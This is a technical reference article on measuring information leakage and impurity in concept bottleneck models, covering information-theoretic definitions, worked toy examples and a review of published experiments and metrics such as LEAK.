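# Metrics for leakage and impurity in concept representations

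## Concept bottleneck models and the extra information in their concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that classifies in two steps. It first predicts a set of attributes that people have named in advance, called concepts, and then predicts a class from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tried it on knee x-rays, where the concepts were signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and the model graded the severity of arthritis. A radiologist can see which signs the model detected and correct it when it has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur.

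All of this assumes that the number standing for "bone spur" carries information only about bone spurs. In practice it often carries other information too, such as information about the final grade or another sign. Researchers call this leakage, which is information about the class or other concepts that a model's concept outputs carry beyond what the true concepts carry. Some definitions count only the extra information about the class, as in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) measured a related property, impurity, as the difference between how well a concept output predicts the true concepts and how well its own true concept predicts them.

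Researchers disagree about whether leakage is a fault. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary when the annotated concepts are not enough to predict the class, as is usual with real data. Those who consider some leakage benign still need to know how much there is, which ordinary accuracy figures do not measure.

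### The two halves and what passes between them

Each training example has three parts: an input x, a list of ground-truth concepts c, which annotators usually record as 0 or 1, and a label y. The concept encoder maps x to the concept outputs, written ĉ. The label predictor maps ĉ to a predicted label and has no other access to x. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses "concept detectors" for the concept encoder and "front-end model" for the label predictor. Concept accuracy is how often ĉ agrees with c, and task accuracy is how often the predicted label is right.

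How much information ĉ can carry depends on its form. A hard output, present or absent, can hold at most one bit, a limit that doesn't apply to probabilities, logits or vectors. A soft output is a probability, such as 0.96. A logit is the unbounded number that a model converts to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), so 3.18 becomes 0.96 and 3.89 becomes 0.98. Other models give each concept a whole vector. The best-known design of this kind comes from *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022). For every concept, its encoder computes a probability p̂ and two vectors, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent", and passes on the mixture p̂ĉ⁺ + (1 − p̂)ĉ⁻.

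Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder and the predictor. Independent training fits the encoder to predict the true concepts, fits the predictor using the true concepts as input, and then joins the two. Sequential training fits the encoder first, then trains the predictor on the encoder's outputs. Joint training fits both together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ gives priority to the label loss, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary network with no concept training.

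In their results on bird photographs, the independent and sequential models misclassified the species in 24.0% and 24.3% of cases, and the joint model in 19.9%. Yet their concept error rates were nearly the same, at 3.4%, 3.4% and 3.1%. Sequential training lets the predictor adapt to the encoder's outputs, but this alone did not reduce species errors. They fell only when joint training let the label loss change the concept outputs themselves. It is unclear from these figures whether the improvement came from better concepts or from outputs that carry information besides the concepts.

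Research on leakage often uses the terms for a model's concept outputs to describe its training as well. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use "hard" for independently trained models that pass on bits, and "soft" and "logit" for jointly trained models that pass on probabilities or logits. They treat hard models as free of leakage by construction, because concept learning is independent of the task and the predictor receives only bits. Passing on only bits does not by itself prevent leakage. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments in which hard outputs also leaked, though less than soft ones.

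People want a readable middle layer so that they can change it. An intervention replaces a concept output with the value that represents the true concept, then recomputes the label. For a hard or soft output, that value is 0 or 1. A logit has no natural value for "certainly present", so Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of that logit over the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. In a concept embedding model, the person changes the mixture. If the model gave a concept a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows that it is present, the expert sets p̂ to 1, and the predictor receives ĉ⁺ instead of 0.1ĉ⁺ + 0.9ĉ⁻.

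Experiments usually simulate the expert by substituting the annotated values. On the knee x-rays, supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade, on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, Koh and colleagues replaced related concepts together, since a person who sees that a wing is red also sees that it is not black.

Intervening on a soft output removes any extra information carried by the exact probability, so many authors expect leakage to make interventions less effective. When concepts are represented as vectors, however, extra information can remain after an intervention because the encoder computes the vector ĉ⁺ from each input.

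### Why concept accuracy misses the surplus

Evaluators normally score a soft output by thresholding it at 0.5. Outputs of 0.96 and 0.98 then both count as "present", and both are correct if the concept is there. The difference between them can therefore encode other information without changing the score.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it does not suffice to determine the label. But suppose the encoder gives cats 0.98 for fur and 0.96 for tail, and gives dogs 0.96 for fur and 0.98 for tail. Every concept prediction is correct, yet a label predictor can always tell cats from dogs by comparing the two numbers.

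Joint training favours such a code. The usual concept loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true value. With both outputs at 0.98, the loss is 0.040 per animal, and lowering one of them to 0.96 raises it to 0.061. A predictor that cannot distinguish cats from dogs has a label loss of 0.693. One that multiplies the difference between the two outputs by 200 and passes the result through a sigmoid has a label loss of 0.018. The code therefore adds 0.02 to the concept loss and removes 0.67 from the label loss, so it reduces the total loss unless λ exceeds about 33. A smaller gap with a larger multiplier would add even less to the concept loss.

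That example is invented, but Parisini and colleagues show the same effect in trained models on a simple task. Each input has two binary concepts, and the label is 1 when at least one is present (y = c₁ OR c₂). They trained a hard model and two soft models, with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01, and plotted the distribution of the first concept's activations over the test set, colouring each case by its true concepts and label.

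In the hard model, the activations cluster near 0 and 1, much like the true concept, except for a peak near 0.5 from the cases where the model is least certain. In the soft model with λ = 1, the activations also vary with the second concept and the label. With λ = 0.01, their distribution resembles the label's more than that of the concept they are supposed to represent.

When concept predictions are thresholded at 0.5, the hard model and the soft model with λ = 1 have essentially the same concept accuracy. Missing concepts cannot explain the extra structure here, because c₁ and c₂ together fully determine the label. The plots cannot quantify this structure, and few real models have only two concepts to plot.

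The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a finer score that avoids the cut at 0.5. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and the negatives 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. In the two-concept demonstration, concept AUC does separate the hard model from the soft one with λ = 1.

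Accuracy can fail to distinguish models in harder cases. On a set of images of coloured objects, Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models that both reached 1.000 on concept accuracy, concept AUC and task accuracy, but behaved very differently when the true concepts replaced their concept outputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had earlier compared two models trained on three independent concepts, one with soft outputs and one with logits. Their accuracies were almost identical, but the correlations among their concept outputs differed widely.

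The OR task is a cut-down version of TabularToy, one of five datasets that recur in this research. The details here follow the versions that Parisini and colleagues used.

- TabularToy has seven-number inputs, computed from three hidden random variables. Each of its three concepts records whether one hidden variable is positive, and the label is 1 when at least two concepts are present. A parameter δ sets the correlation between the hidden variables, and through it the dependence between the concepts.
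- dSprites consists of small black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, with five binary concepts for shape, size, rotation and position, and eight classes.
- 3dshapes consists of colour images of a solid object, with six binary concepts for the hues of floor, wall and object and for the object's size, shape and orientation, and twelve classes. In both image sets a parameter γ raises the dependence between concepts from none at γ = 0.
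- CUB, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, has 11,788 photographs, 112 binary attributes such as wing colour, and 200 species. In the common preparation, which Koh and colleagues introduced, a majority vote gives every bird of a species the same attributes.
- HAM10K has skin-lesion images with 18 concepts for visible structure, and asks whether the lesion is benign or malignant. The version with concept annotations has 6,498 images.

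The three synthetic datasets let an experimenter choose how the label depends on the concepts and how much the concepts depend on each other. CUB and HAM10K don't allow this control, but they are closer to the settings where people would want to use these models.

### Entropy, mutual information and probes

Researchers use information theory to measure how much information a concept output carries. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which gives 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. In the OR task, if the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the label is 1 three-quarters of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits.

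Mutual information, I(a; b), is how many bits knowing a removes from the uncertainty about b. It equals H(b) − H(b | a), where H(b) is the uncertainty about b and H(b | a) is the uncertainty that remains once a is known. In the OR task, the label y has an uncertainty of H(y) = 0.81 bits. When the first concept, c₁, is 1, the label is certain, and when c₁ is 0, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average half a bit of uncertainty remains, so I(c₁; y) is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. An output for the first concept that also revealed the label would have the full 0.81 bits of mutual information with y.

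Mutual information is symmetric and detects any statistical dependence, whereas ordinary correlation detects only linear dependence. As Pinkard and Waller (2022) explain in *A visual introduction to information theory*, it also keeps its meaning for continuous quantities such as probabilities and logits. Entropy does not, because its continuous counterpart can be negative and changes with the units of measurement, which causes problems for any score that divides by it.

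Conditional mutual information measures how much one variable adds about another when a third is already known. For leakage, the relevant form is I(y; ĉ | c), which Makonnen and colleagues write as H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c). This is the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts, minus the uncertainty that remains once the concept outputs are also known. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, all with fur and tails, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the outputs 0.96 and 0.98 remove it, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. It would be 0 if the model passed on hard bits instead, marking both concepts "present" for every animal.

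These probabilities are unknown for a trained network, so researchers estimate the quantities from a finite sample of outputs. A common shortcut is to train a probe, a separate classifier that tests what a representation can predict. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the outputs is enough for the prediction, while a small neural network can also find nonlinear patterns. In the cat-and-dog case, a probe that uses only the fur output, with a threshold of 0.97, identifies the animal 100% of the time. A probe that uses the true fur concept is right 50% of the time because the concept is always 1.

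However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting neural networks, stresses that high probe accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from a representation, but not that the model depends on it. The probe on the fur output would still score 100% if the label predictor gave that output a weight of zero.

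## The quantities that the metrics try to estimate

Even with the exact joint distribution of images, concepts, outputs and labels, which would make probes and estimators unnecessary, one would still have to choose which quantity to compute. Five candidates recur in the literature, and on the same model one can be 0 while another is large.

### Five candidates

Excess label information is I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y), the number of bits by which output i is more informative about the label than the true concept i. It is 1 bit for the fur output in the cat-and-dog example. Espinosa Zarlenga calls any positive difference task leakage. Parisini and colleagues also count only positive values, and take a negative difference to mean that the model learned the concept poorly. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for these models, defines leakage more broadly, as predictive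 information beyond the concepts that the bottleneck should represent, but measures this per-concept difference.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) treats a special case in which the label depends only on factors that the concepts should not cover. The true concepts then don't help predict the label, so the natural baseline is a predictor that uses only the frequency of each label. The paper defines leakage as how much the best predictor using the outputs improves on that baseline in average log-likelihood. It proves that this gain is at least I(ĉ; y) and at most the information that the extraneous factors carry about the label.

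Espinosa Zarlenga measures excess information between one concept's output and another true concept, as I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ). Parisini and colleagues measure it between two outputs, as I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ). Both subtract the information that the true concepts share, because real concepts are seldom independent and even a perfect model would otherwise appear to have leakage or impurity. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) gives the example of fruit. A variable that encodes only the shape of a banana is still informative about colour, since bananas are mostly yellow and almost never red.

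Makonnen and colleagues try to estimate conditional leakage, I(y; ĉ | c). It covers all the outputs together and fits the label-only definition of leakage in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*. It can't be negative, and it can't exceed I(y; x | c), because the encoder computes the outputs from the image. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing by this upper bound to get the share of the available extra information that the model passes on. Espinosa Zarlenga also uses the bound to express the incompleteness of a concept set. When the concepts fully determine the label, the bound and conditional leakage are both 0, whatever the encoder does.

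Purity relative to the oracle compares a model's concept outputs with the true concepts and does not involve the label. It is the absence of impurity as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define it. They measure predictive power with probes, but the ideal version in bits is the full table of differences I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ), including i = j. Both positive and negative differences count as impurity, so an output that holds too little information about its own concept is also impure. Alshami and colleagues use "purity" for a different quantity, the gap between how well the best-matching and second-best-matching outputs match a given true concept. If two true concepts always occur together, this gap is 0 even for a perfect model, although the model's purity relative to the oracle is perfect.

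Minimality is the strictest of the five. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires each output to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. An output is minimal if I(ĉᵢ; x | cᵢ) = 0, which means that once the true concept is known, the output provides no further information about the image. They prove that a minimal output contains no information, beyond what cᵢ provides, about the other concepts or about nuisances, their term for features of the image that are irrelevant to the task. They prefer one test for both because nuisances are rarely annotated.

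Few real outputs could pass that test exactly. Most concept encoders are deterministic, so the same image always gives the same output. I(ĉᵢ; x | cᵢ) then equals H(ĉᵢ | cᵢ), which is all the variation in the output among images with the same true concept. It is 0 only if the output takes one fixed value when the concept is present and one when it is absent. Even a hard output fails if it makes mistakes. An error rate of 11% in each direction gives an H(ĉᵢ | cᵢ) of half a bit.

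### Lost information can hide leaked information

Two of the five quantities look like different ways to write the same thing. One could subtract what the true concepts reveal about the label from what the outputs reveal, or one could condition on the true concepts. The chain rule for mutual information shows how the results differ. It splits the information that ĉ and c jointly give about y in either order:

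I(y; ĉ, c) = I(y; c) + I(y; ĉ | c)

I(y; ĉ, c) = I(y; ĉ) + I(y; c | ĉ)

The left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides are too. Rearranging gives

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ).

The first term on the right is conditional leakage. The second is lost information, which is what the true concepts would still add about the label once the outputs are known. A difference score gives only the difference between the two terms.

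As an example of this cancellation, suppose the label consists of two independent fair bits, an annotated concept c₁ and an unannotated property u. The encoder gets c₁ wrong at random in 11% of images, and its output also indicates u, again with 11% errors. That error rate leaves half a bit of uncertainty about a fair bit, so the outputs give 0.5 bits about c₁ and 0.5 bits about u, or 1 bit about the label. The true concepts also give 1 bit, all of it about c₁. The difference is 1 − 1 = 0, even though half a bit about u has leaked. Encoders this inaccurate occur in practice. Almudévar and colleagues measured a concept accuracy of 84.8% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

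Setting negative differences to 0 does not undo the cancellation between leaked and lost information, so a difference of 0 is compatible with any amount of leakage. A positive difference is more useful because it gives a lower bound. Lost information is never negative, so the leaked information must be at least as large as the difference.

The same identity holds for a single output and its concept:

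I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) = I(y; ĉᵢ | cᵢ) − I(y; cᵢ | ĉᵢ).

But here the leaked term covers everything beyond concept i, including what the other true concepts would have supplied. All the excess in a single output may therefore disappear once all the concepts are known.

### Four cases with known answers

The four cases below are original to this reference. Each has two independent concepts, c₁ and c₂, each present in half the images. The cases are simple enough to solve exactly, and each isolates one way the five quantities differ.

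- COPY. The label is y = c₁ OR c₂. The output ĉ₂ equals c₂, but ĉ₁ encodes both concepts. When c₁ is absent it reads 0.02 or 0.04, and when c₁ is present it reads 0.96 or 0.98, with the higher value of each pair meaning that c₂ is present.
- SPLIT KEY. The label is the pair (c₁, u), which makes four classes. The bit u is visible in the image, but nobody annotated it. The image also contains an irrelevant random bit r, such as whether the brightness of one pixel is odd or even. Besides its own concept, ĉ₁ carries r, and ĉ₂ carries r XOR u, which is 1 when r and u differ.
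- BACKGROUND. The label is y = c₁ OR c₂, and ĉ₂ equals c₂. Besides c₁, ĉ₁ carries the colour of the background, which is light or dark equally often and unrelated to the concepts and the label.
- BLUR. The label is y = c₁ OR c₂. On sharp images both outputs equal the true concepts. Half the images, chosen at random, are too blurry to show either concept, and on those both outputs read 0.5, which is the correct probability.

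In COPY, SPLIT KEY and BACKGROUND, concept accuracy is 100%. The ideal quantities, in bits, are as follows.

| | COPY | SPLIT KEY | BACKGROUND | BLUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess label information in ĉ₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Excess between ĉ₁ and the true concept c₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess between ĉ₁ and the output ĉ₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional leakage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest departure from the oracle | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
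| Information in ĉ₁ about the image beyond c₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is the violation of minimality. It is 1 bit in all four cases, so minimality alone cannot tell them apart.

### Information that another concept already supplies

In COPY, ĉ₁ reveals the whole label, so it gives 0.81 bits of information about y, half a bit more than the 0.31 that c₁ gives. Conditional leakage is still 0 because c₁ and c₂ together determine y, so the outputs can't add any information about it. It would also be 0 for all the trained OR models of Parisini and colleagues, even the one with λ = 0.01.

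Whether COPY counts as leakage depends on what "beyond the concepts" means. It does not count under the definition in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, because the concept labels together contain everything that the outputs reveal about the class. But people read and correct concepts one at a time, so the output ĉ₁ misleads them. The duplicate may even help the model. Parisini and colleagues note that information shared between concepts can work as error correction, since the label predictor can get it from another concept when one concept prediction is bad.

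That second route causes problems when a person makes the correction. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, which assume that each output splits into a part that an intervention changes and a residue that it doesn't. Sufficiency requires the residues to supply whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts. Localisation requires the changeable part of each output to carry as much information about the label, given everything else the predictor receives, as the true concept does given the other true concepts. COPY fails localisation because c₂ adds half a bit of information about the label once c₁ is known, while ĉ₂ adds none once ĉ₁ is known. A predictor that takes both concepts from ĉ₁ would ignore a correction to ĉ₂. COPY should therefore count as leakage between concepts, even though its conditional leakage is 0.

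### Information that no single output holds

SPLIT KEY is the reverse case. The bit r is unrelated to u, so ĉ₁ gives 1 bit about the label, as c₁ does. The bit r XOR u is also uninformative alone, because if r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is r XOR u, whatever u is. Therefore ĉ₂ gives 0 bits about the label, as c₂ does. The two outputs are independent, and each predicts the true concepts exactly as the oracle does. But both outputs together are enough to recover u, by XORing r with r XOR u. The true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the label and the outputs remove it, so conditional leakage is 1 bit, the most that the image allows.

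Information theorists call this synergy. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) describes how to split the information that two variables have about a third into four parts: information that both have, information that only the first has, information that only the second has, and synergistic information that appears only when the two are combined. XOR is its example of synergy. The decomposition explains why excess label information can be too low or too high. It can be too low because it is calculated for one output at a time, which misses synergistic information. It can be too high because each output is compared only with its own concept, so information that another concept already supplies is counted as excess, as in COPY. No average over single outputs can correct either error.

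Minimality detects SPLIT KEY only because r comes from the image. If the encoder instead drew r from an internal random generator and used the same draw for both outputs, each output alone would be independent of everything in the image except its own concept. Each would therefore count as minimal, but the pair would still reveal u. This cannot happen with the encoder of Almudévar and colleagues, because it adds noise to each output separately.

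SPLIT KEY is leakage on any definition that covers the outputs as a set, because the label predictor uses a property that is not one of the bottleneck's named concepts. It could still be benign in Espinosa Zarlenga's sense. If each output is a vector and an intervention changes only the part for the concept, then r and r XOR u survive as residues, they supply the missing bit, and both conditions hold. If each output is a single number that a person overwrites with 0 or 1, no residue remains and sufficiency fails. Both versions leak 1 bit, so no measure of the amount of leakage can distinguish them. Training probably seldom finds an exact code of this kind, because neither half lowers the label loss without the other, but pairwise measures cannot rule one out.

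### Information that is irrelevant to the label

The background colour in BACKGROUND affects only one of the quantities, minimality. Almudévar and Ortega found the same pattern in an artificial test, in which they added increasing amounts of unrelated noise to variables that each encoded one factor. The noise changed their minimality score but not the established measures of disentanglement (the separation of factors into different variables) they compared it with.

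Trained models keep such details. Almudévar and colleagues estimated the share of uncertainty about an irrelevant feature that the outputs removed beyond what the true concepts removed. For the vertical position in images of a robot arm, the share was 7.4% in ordinary concept bottleneck models and 15.5% in concept embedding models. For the orientation of the scene in 3dshapes, it was 20.6% and 40.9%, respectively. These details don't help predict the label, so reducing label loss cannot be the direct reason the models keep them. In the team's own model, whose training penalises departures from minimality, the share was 0.0% for both features.

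Almudévar and colleagues define leakage as any information in the outputs that the concepts cannot account for, which includes BACKGROUND. Most other definitions require the surplus information to concern the label or another concept. Outputs can hold information about extraneous factors without holding any about the label. For example, if the extraneous factors are position and colour, and the label depends only on position, an output that encodes only colour has information about those factors but none about the label. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* argues that leakage about the label can be 0 only if the outputs hold nothing about the extraneous factors, which would close the gap between these definitions, but it applies the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction. The inequality implies that outputs can hold at most as much information about the label as about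 the factors that determine it, and it allows them to hold less.

It seems better to call BACKGROUND a failure of minimality and keep the word "leakage" for the other cases. The stricter standard still has a purpose, because colour is harmless only as long as it is unrelated to the label. If most dark backgrounds came from one hospital with sicker patients, the same encoder would produce the same outputs, but they would carry information about the diagnosis.

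### Shared uncertainty

In BLUR, each output takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Both outputs are 0.5 with probability 1/2, and each of the four sharp combinations of 0 and 1 has probability 1/8, so the entropy of the pair is 2 bits. The outputs therefore share 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit, although the true concepts share none. The shared bit encodes whether the image is blurry. An output of 0.5 implies that the other output is also 0.5 but gives no information about the other concept, so the excess between ĉ₁ and c₂ is 0.

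The two versions of excess between concepts therefore differ by a full bit here, although they agree in COPY. The version that compares outputs with outputs counts anything the outputs have in common, including a shared source of uncertainty. The peak near 0.5 in the hard model of Parisini and colleagues is a practical example, although thresholding removed those values before they reached the label predictor.

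None of the label quantities suggests leakage in BLUR. The output ĉ₁ is uninformative on half the images, so it gives only half as much information about the label as c₁ does (0.16 bits instead of 0.31) and only half a bit about its own concept. Purity relative to the oracle counts this deficit as a departure, just as it would count a surplus. If a score uses only the size of the difference, a reader could mistake poor image quality for contamination.

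Minimality penalizes BLUR most heavily. Almudévar and Ortega's score divides the information that an output shares with its concept by all the information that it shares with the image. In COPY, ĉ₁ scores 1/2. In BLUR it scores 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, so an output that correctly expresses uncertainty scores lower than one that hides a copy of another concept. Training cannot remove this violation without making the outputs less accurate as probabilities. The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues pulls each output towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. When an image doesn't reveal whether the concept is present, the encoder's best output is halfway between the two, which again distinguishes blurry images from sharp ones. A larger network would not help with such images, although Almudévar and colleagues suggest that removing all surplus information depends on the network's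 capacity.

BLUR as it stands should not be described as having leakage, but this conclusion depends on the blur being random. If severely ill patients moved more during an x-ray, and the annotated signs did not fully determine the diagnosis, an output of 0.5 would be evidence of illness beyond what the signs provide. Conditional leakage would then be positive, even though every output was still the correct probability of its concept given the image.

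## Predicting the label from concepts that should not reveal it

The earliest experiments on leakage constructed cases where the right answer was known in advance, so they did not need to estimate these quantities. If the true concepts contain no information about the label, a predictor that uses only the concept outputs should do no better than guessing. Any accuracy above chance must come from surplus information in those outputs.

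### Digits without fours and fives

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built such a case from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The label was whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test data, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both true concepts are therefore 0 for every remaining image, so they can't help predict the label.

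They trained the model sequentially. They first trained the concept encoder, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, to output a probability for each concept. They then froze it and trained a second network of the same design to predict parity from the two probabilities. This second network reached 69% accuracy on test images, against an expected 50%. Because the true concepts are constant here, conditional leakage is I(ĉ; y). On a balanced yes/no label, 69% accuracy leaves at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty, so at least 0.11 bits leaked.

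The label loss never reached this encoder, so it was not trained to encode parity. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it preserves part of the layout of the data. The "four" and "five" outputs had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Since every annotation was 0, the information must lie in how close to 0 each output came.

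*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* described a code that joint training rewards, but this experiment shows that leakage can occur without that reward. It also shows that an ordinary label predictor will use the leaked information when it has nothing else to use. It doesn't show how much a model with useful concepts would leak, or whether its label predictor would rely on the leaked information as much.

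*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeats the idea with synthetic data whose concepts are uninformative by design. Soft outputs again gave high accuracy, while hard outputs lowered it to about 0.5, as expected for uninformative concepts. The paper also tests Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random units switched off and averages the results. Averaging soft predictions gave higher accuracy than averaging hard ones on every dataset, which the paper attributes to leakage through the soft values.

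Hard outputs are a less reliable control when the concepts are merely meaningless. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and drew random hyperplanes through pixel space. Each concept recorded which side of one hyperplane an image fell on. They then predicted parity from the hard and soft versions of these concepts. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

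| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The hard concepts predicted the label with more than 50% accuracy even though they had no recognizable human meaning. This is probably because the hyperplanes had only positive coefficients, so each concept roughly recorded whether a digit contained more than a certain amount of ink, and a 0 usually contains more than a 1. When concepts are relevant to the label in this way, the gap between soft and hard accuracy (14 points with 100 concepts) is a better measure of the extra information in soft concepts than the gap between soft accuracy and chance.

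The size of the surplus also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. On a synthetic task with three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained model reached 95.9% when its concept outputs were unbounded numbers and 89.5% when a sigmoid limited them to between 0 and 1. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that high task accuracy does not show that the concepts themselves are related to the label.

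### Using the true concepts as the baseline

Most real concepts are relevant to the label, so the baseline has to be how well the true concepts predict it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used this baseline on the knee x-rays. They trained each model with only one of the ten concepts and compared it with a concept oracle, which predicts the arthritis grade from that concept's true value.

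The oracle's root mean square error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. With the tenth concept alone, the joint model's error was 0.44, against 0.80 for the oracle. Supplying all ten concepts reduced the joint model's error only to 0.42, so the value for the tenth concept, which was supposed to represent one sign of arthritis, carried nearly all the information the full model used.

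The sequential models' errors were no higher than the oracle's for any of the ten concepts and were as much as 0.09 lower, with standard deviations below 0.01. This fits the result on the digits, where sequential training did not prevent leakage either. Margeloiu and colleagues nonetheless say that the sequential and independent models performed similarly to the oracle. They suggest that independent training may be the only way to get a model that works as intended.

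The comparison does not show whether the surplus comes from the nine concepts that the experimenters left out, features of the x-ray that no concept covers, or both. One-concept models are also an extreme case, because joint training is more likely to put extra information into an output when the other nine are missing.

Mahinpei and colleagues used the same kind of baseline in a milder case. The label was 1 when at least two of three independent concepts were present, but their model had outputs for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts determine the label half the time and otherwise leave both labels equally likely, which limits the AUC to 0.875. A network trained on these true values reached that limit, whereas the jointly trained model reached 0.999. To find which outputs encoded the missing concept, they computed the AUC of each output as a predictor of each true concept.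 Both outputs predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas an output that encoded only its own concept would have scored about 0.5.

### LEAK: an average over growing sets of concepts

In these experiments, someone had to know which concepts are irrelevant or choose which ones to leave out. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called LEAK that replaces this judgement with a ranking computed from the data. For a model with k concepts, LEAK is computed as follows.

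1. Rank the concepts by the correlation between their true values and the label, from lowest to highest.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts in the ranking. Train one linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary, to predict the label from their true values, and another to predict it from the model's outputs for them.
3. Subtract the F1 score of the classifier on true values from that of the classifier on outputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives that the classifier finds.
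4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, set negative gaps to 0, and average the gaps.
5. Divide by Z, which is 1 minus the average F1 score on true values, so that the highest possible score is 1.

When ℓ is small, the true concepts should predict the label poorly, so a concept output that predicts it well must contain other information. Because LEAK trains new classifiers, it tests what information the concept outputs contain, not whether the label predictor uses that information.

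Debole and colleagues tested LEAK on simulated outputs for 16 independent concepts, only four of which determined the label. Random outputs scored 0.021, and true concepts with added noise scored 0.001. Outputs made from the label plus noise scored between 0.577 and 0.962, with higher scores when there was less noise. They also used a random matrix to make each output a weighted sum of all 16 true concepts. These outputs scored about 0.58. Such a mixture is almost always reversible, so the full set of outputs contains exactly the information in the true concepts. LEAK therefore detects information that has moved between concepts as well as information from outside the concept set.

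The main experiment compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model, trained on human annotations, with four models that get their annotations from vision-language models (networks trained on images and text together). The datasets were a version of 3dshapes with 42 concepts, the bird photographs of CUB, and the celebrity portraits of CelebA, where the models predict the recorded gender from 39 attributes. The table gives LEAK, with each model's own F1 score for the label in parentheses.

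| Model | 3dshapes | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.18 (0.99) | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.69) |
| Naïve | 0.14 (0.54) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.02 (0.66) |
| LaBo | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.42 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.27) |
| LF-CBM | 0.64 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.99) | 0.01 (0.68) |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 (0.52) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.60) |

A low score does not always mean little leakage. Debole and colleagues warn that a model with poor label accuracy will have small or negative gaps, as LaBo does on CUB. Because each gap is a difference, lost information can again cancel out leaked information. Across 25 models trained on CUB, the rank correlation between label F1 and LEAK was 0.97. Debole and colleagues take this to mean that leakage can boost label accuracy, but the score may also rise because a positive gap requires accurate outputs.

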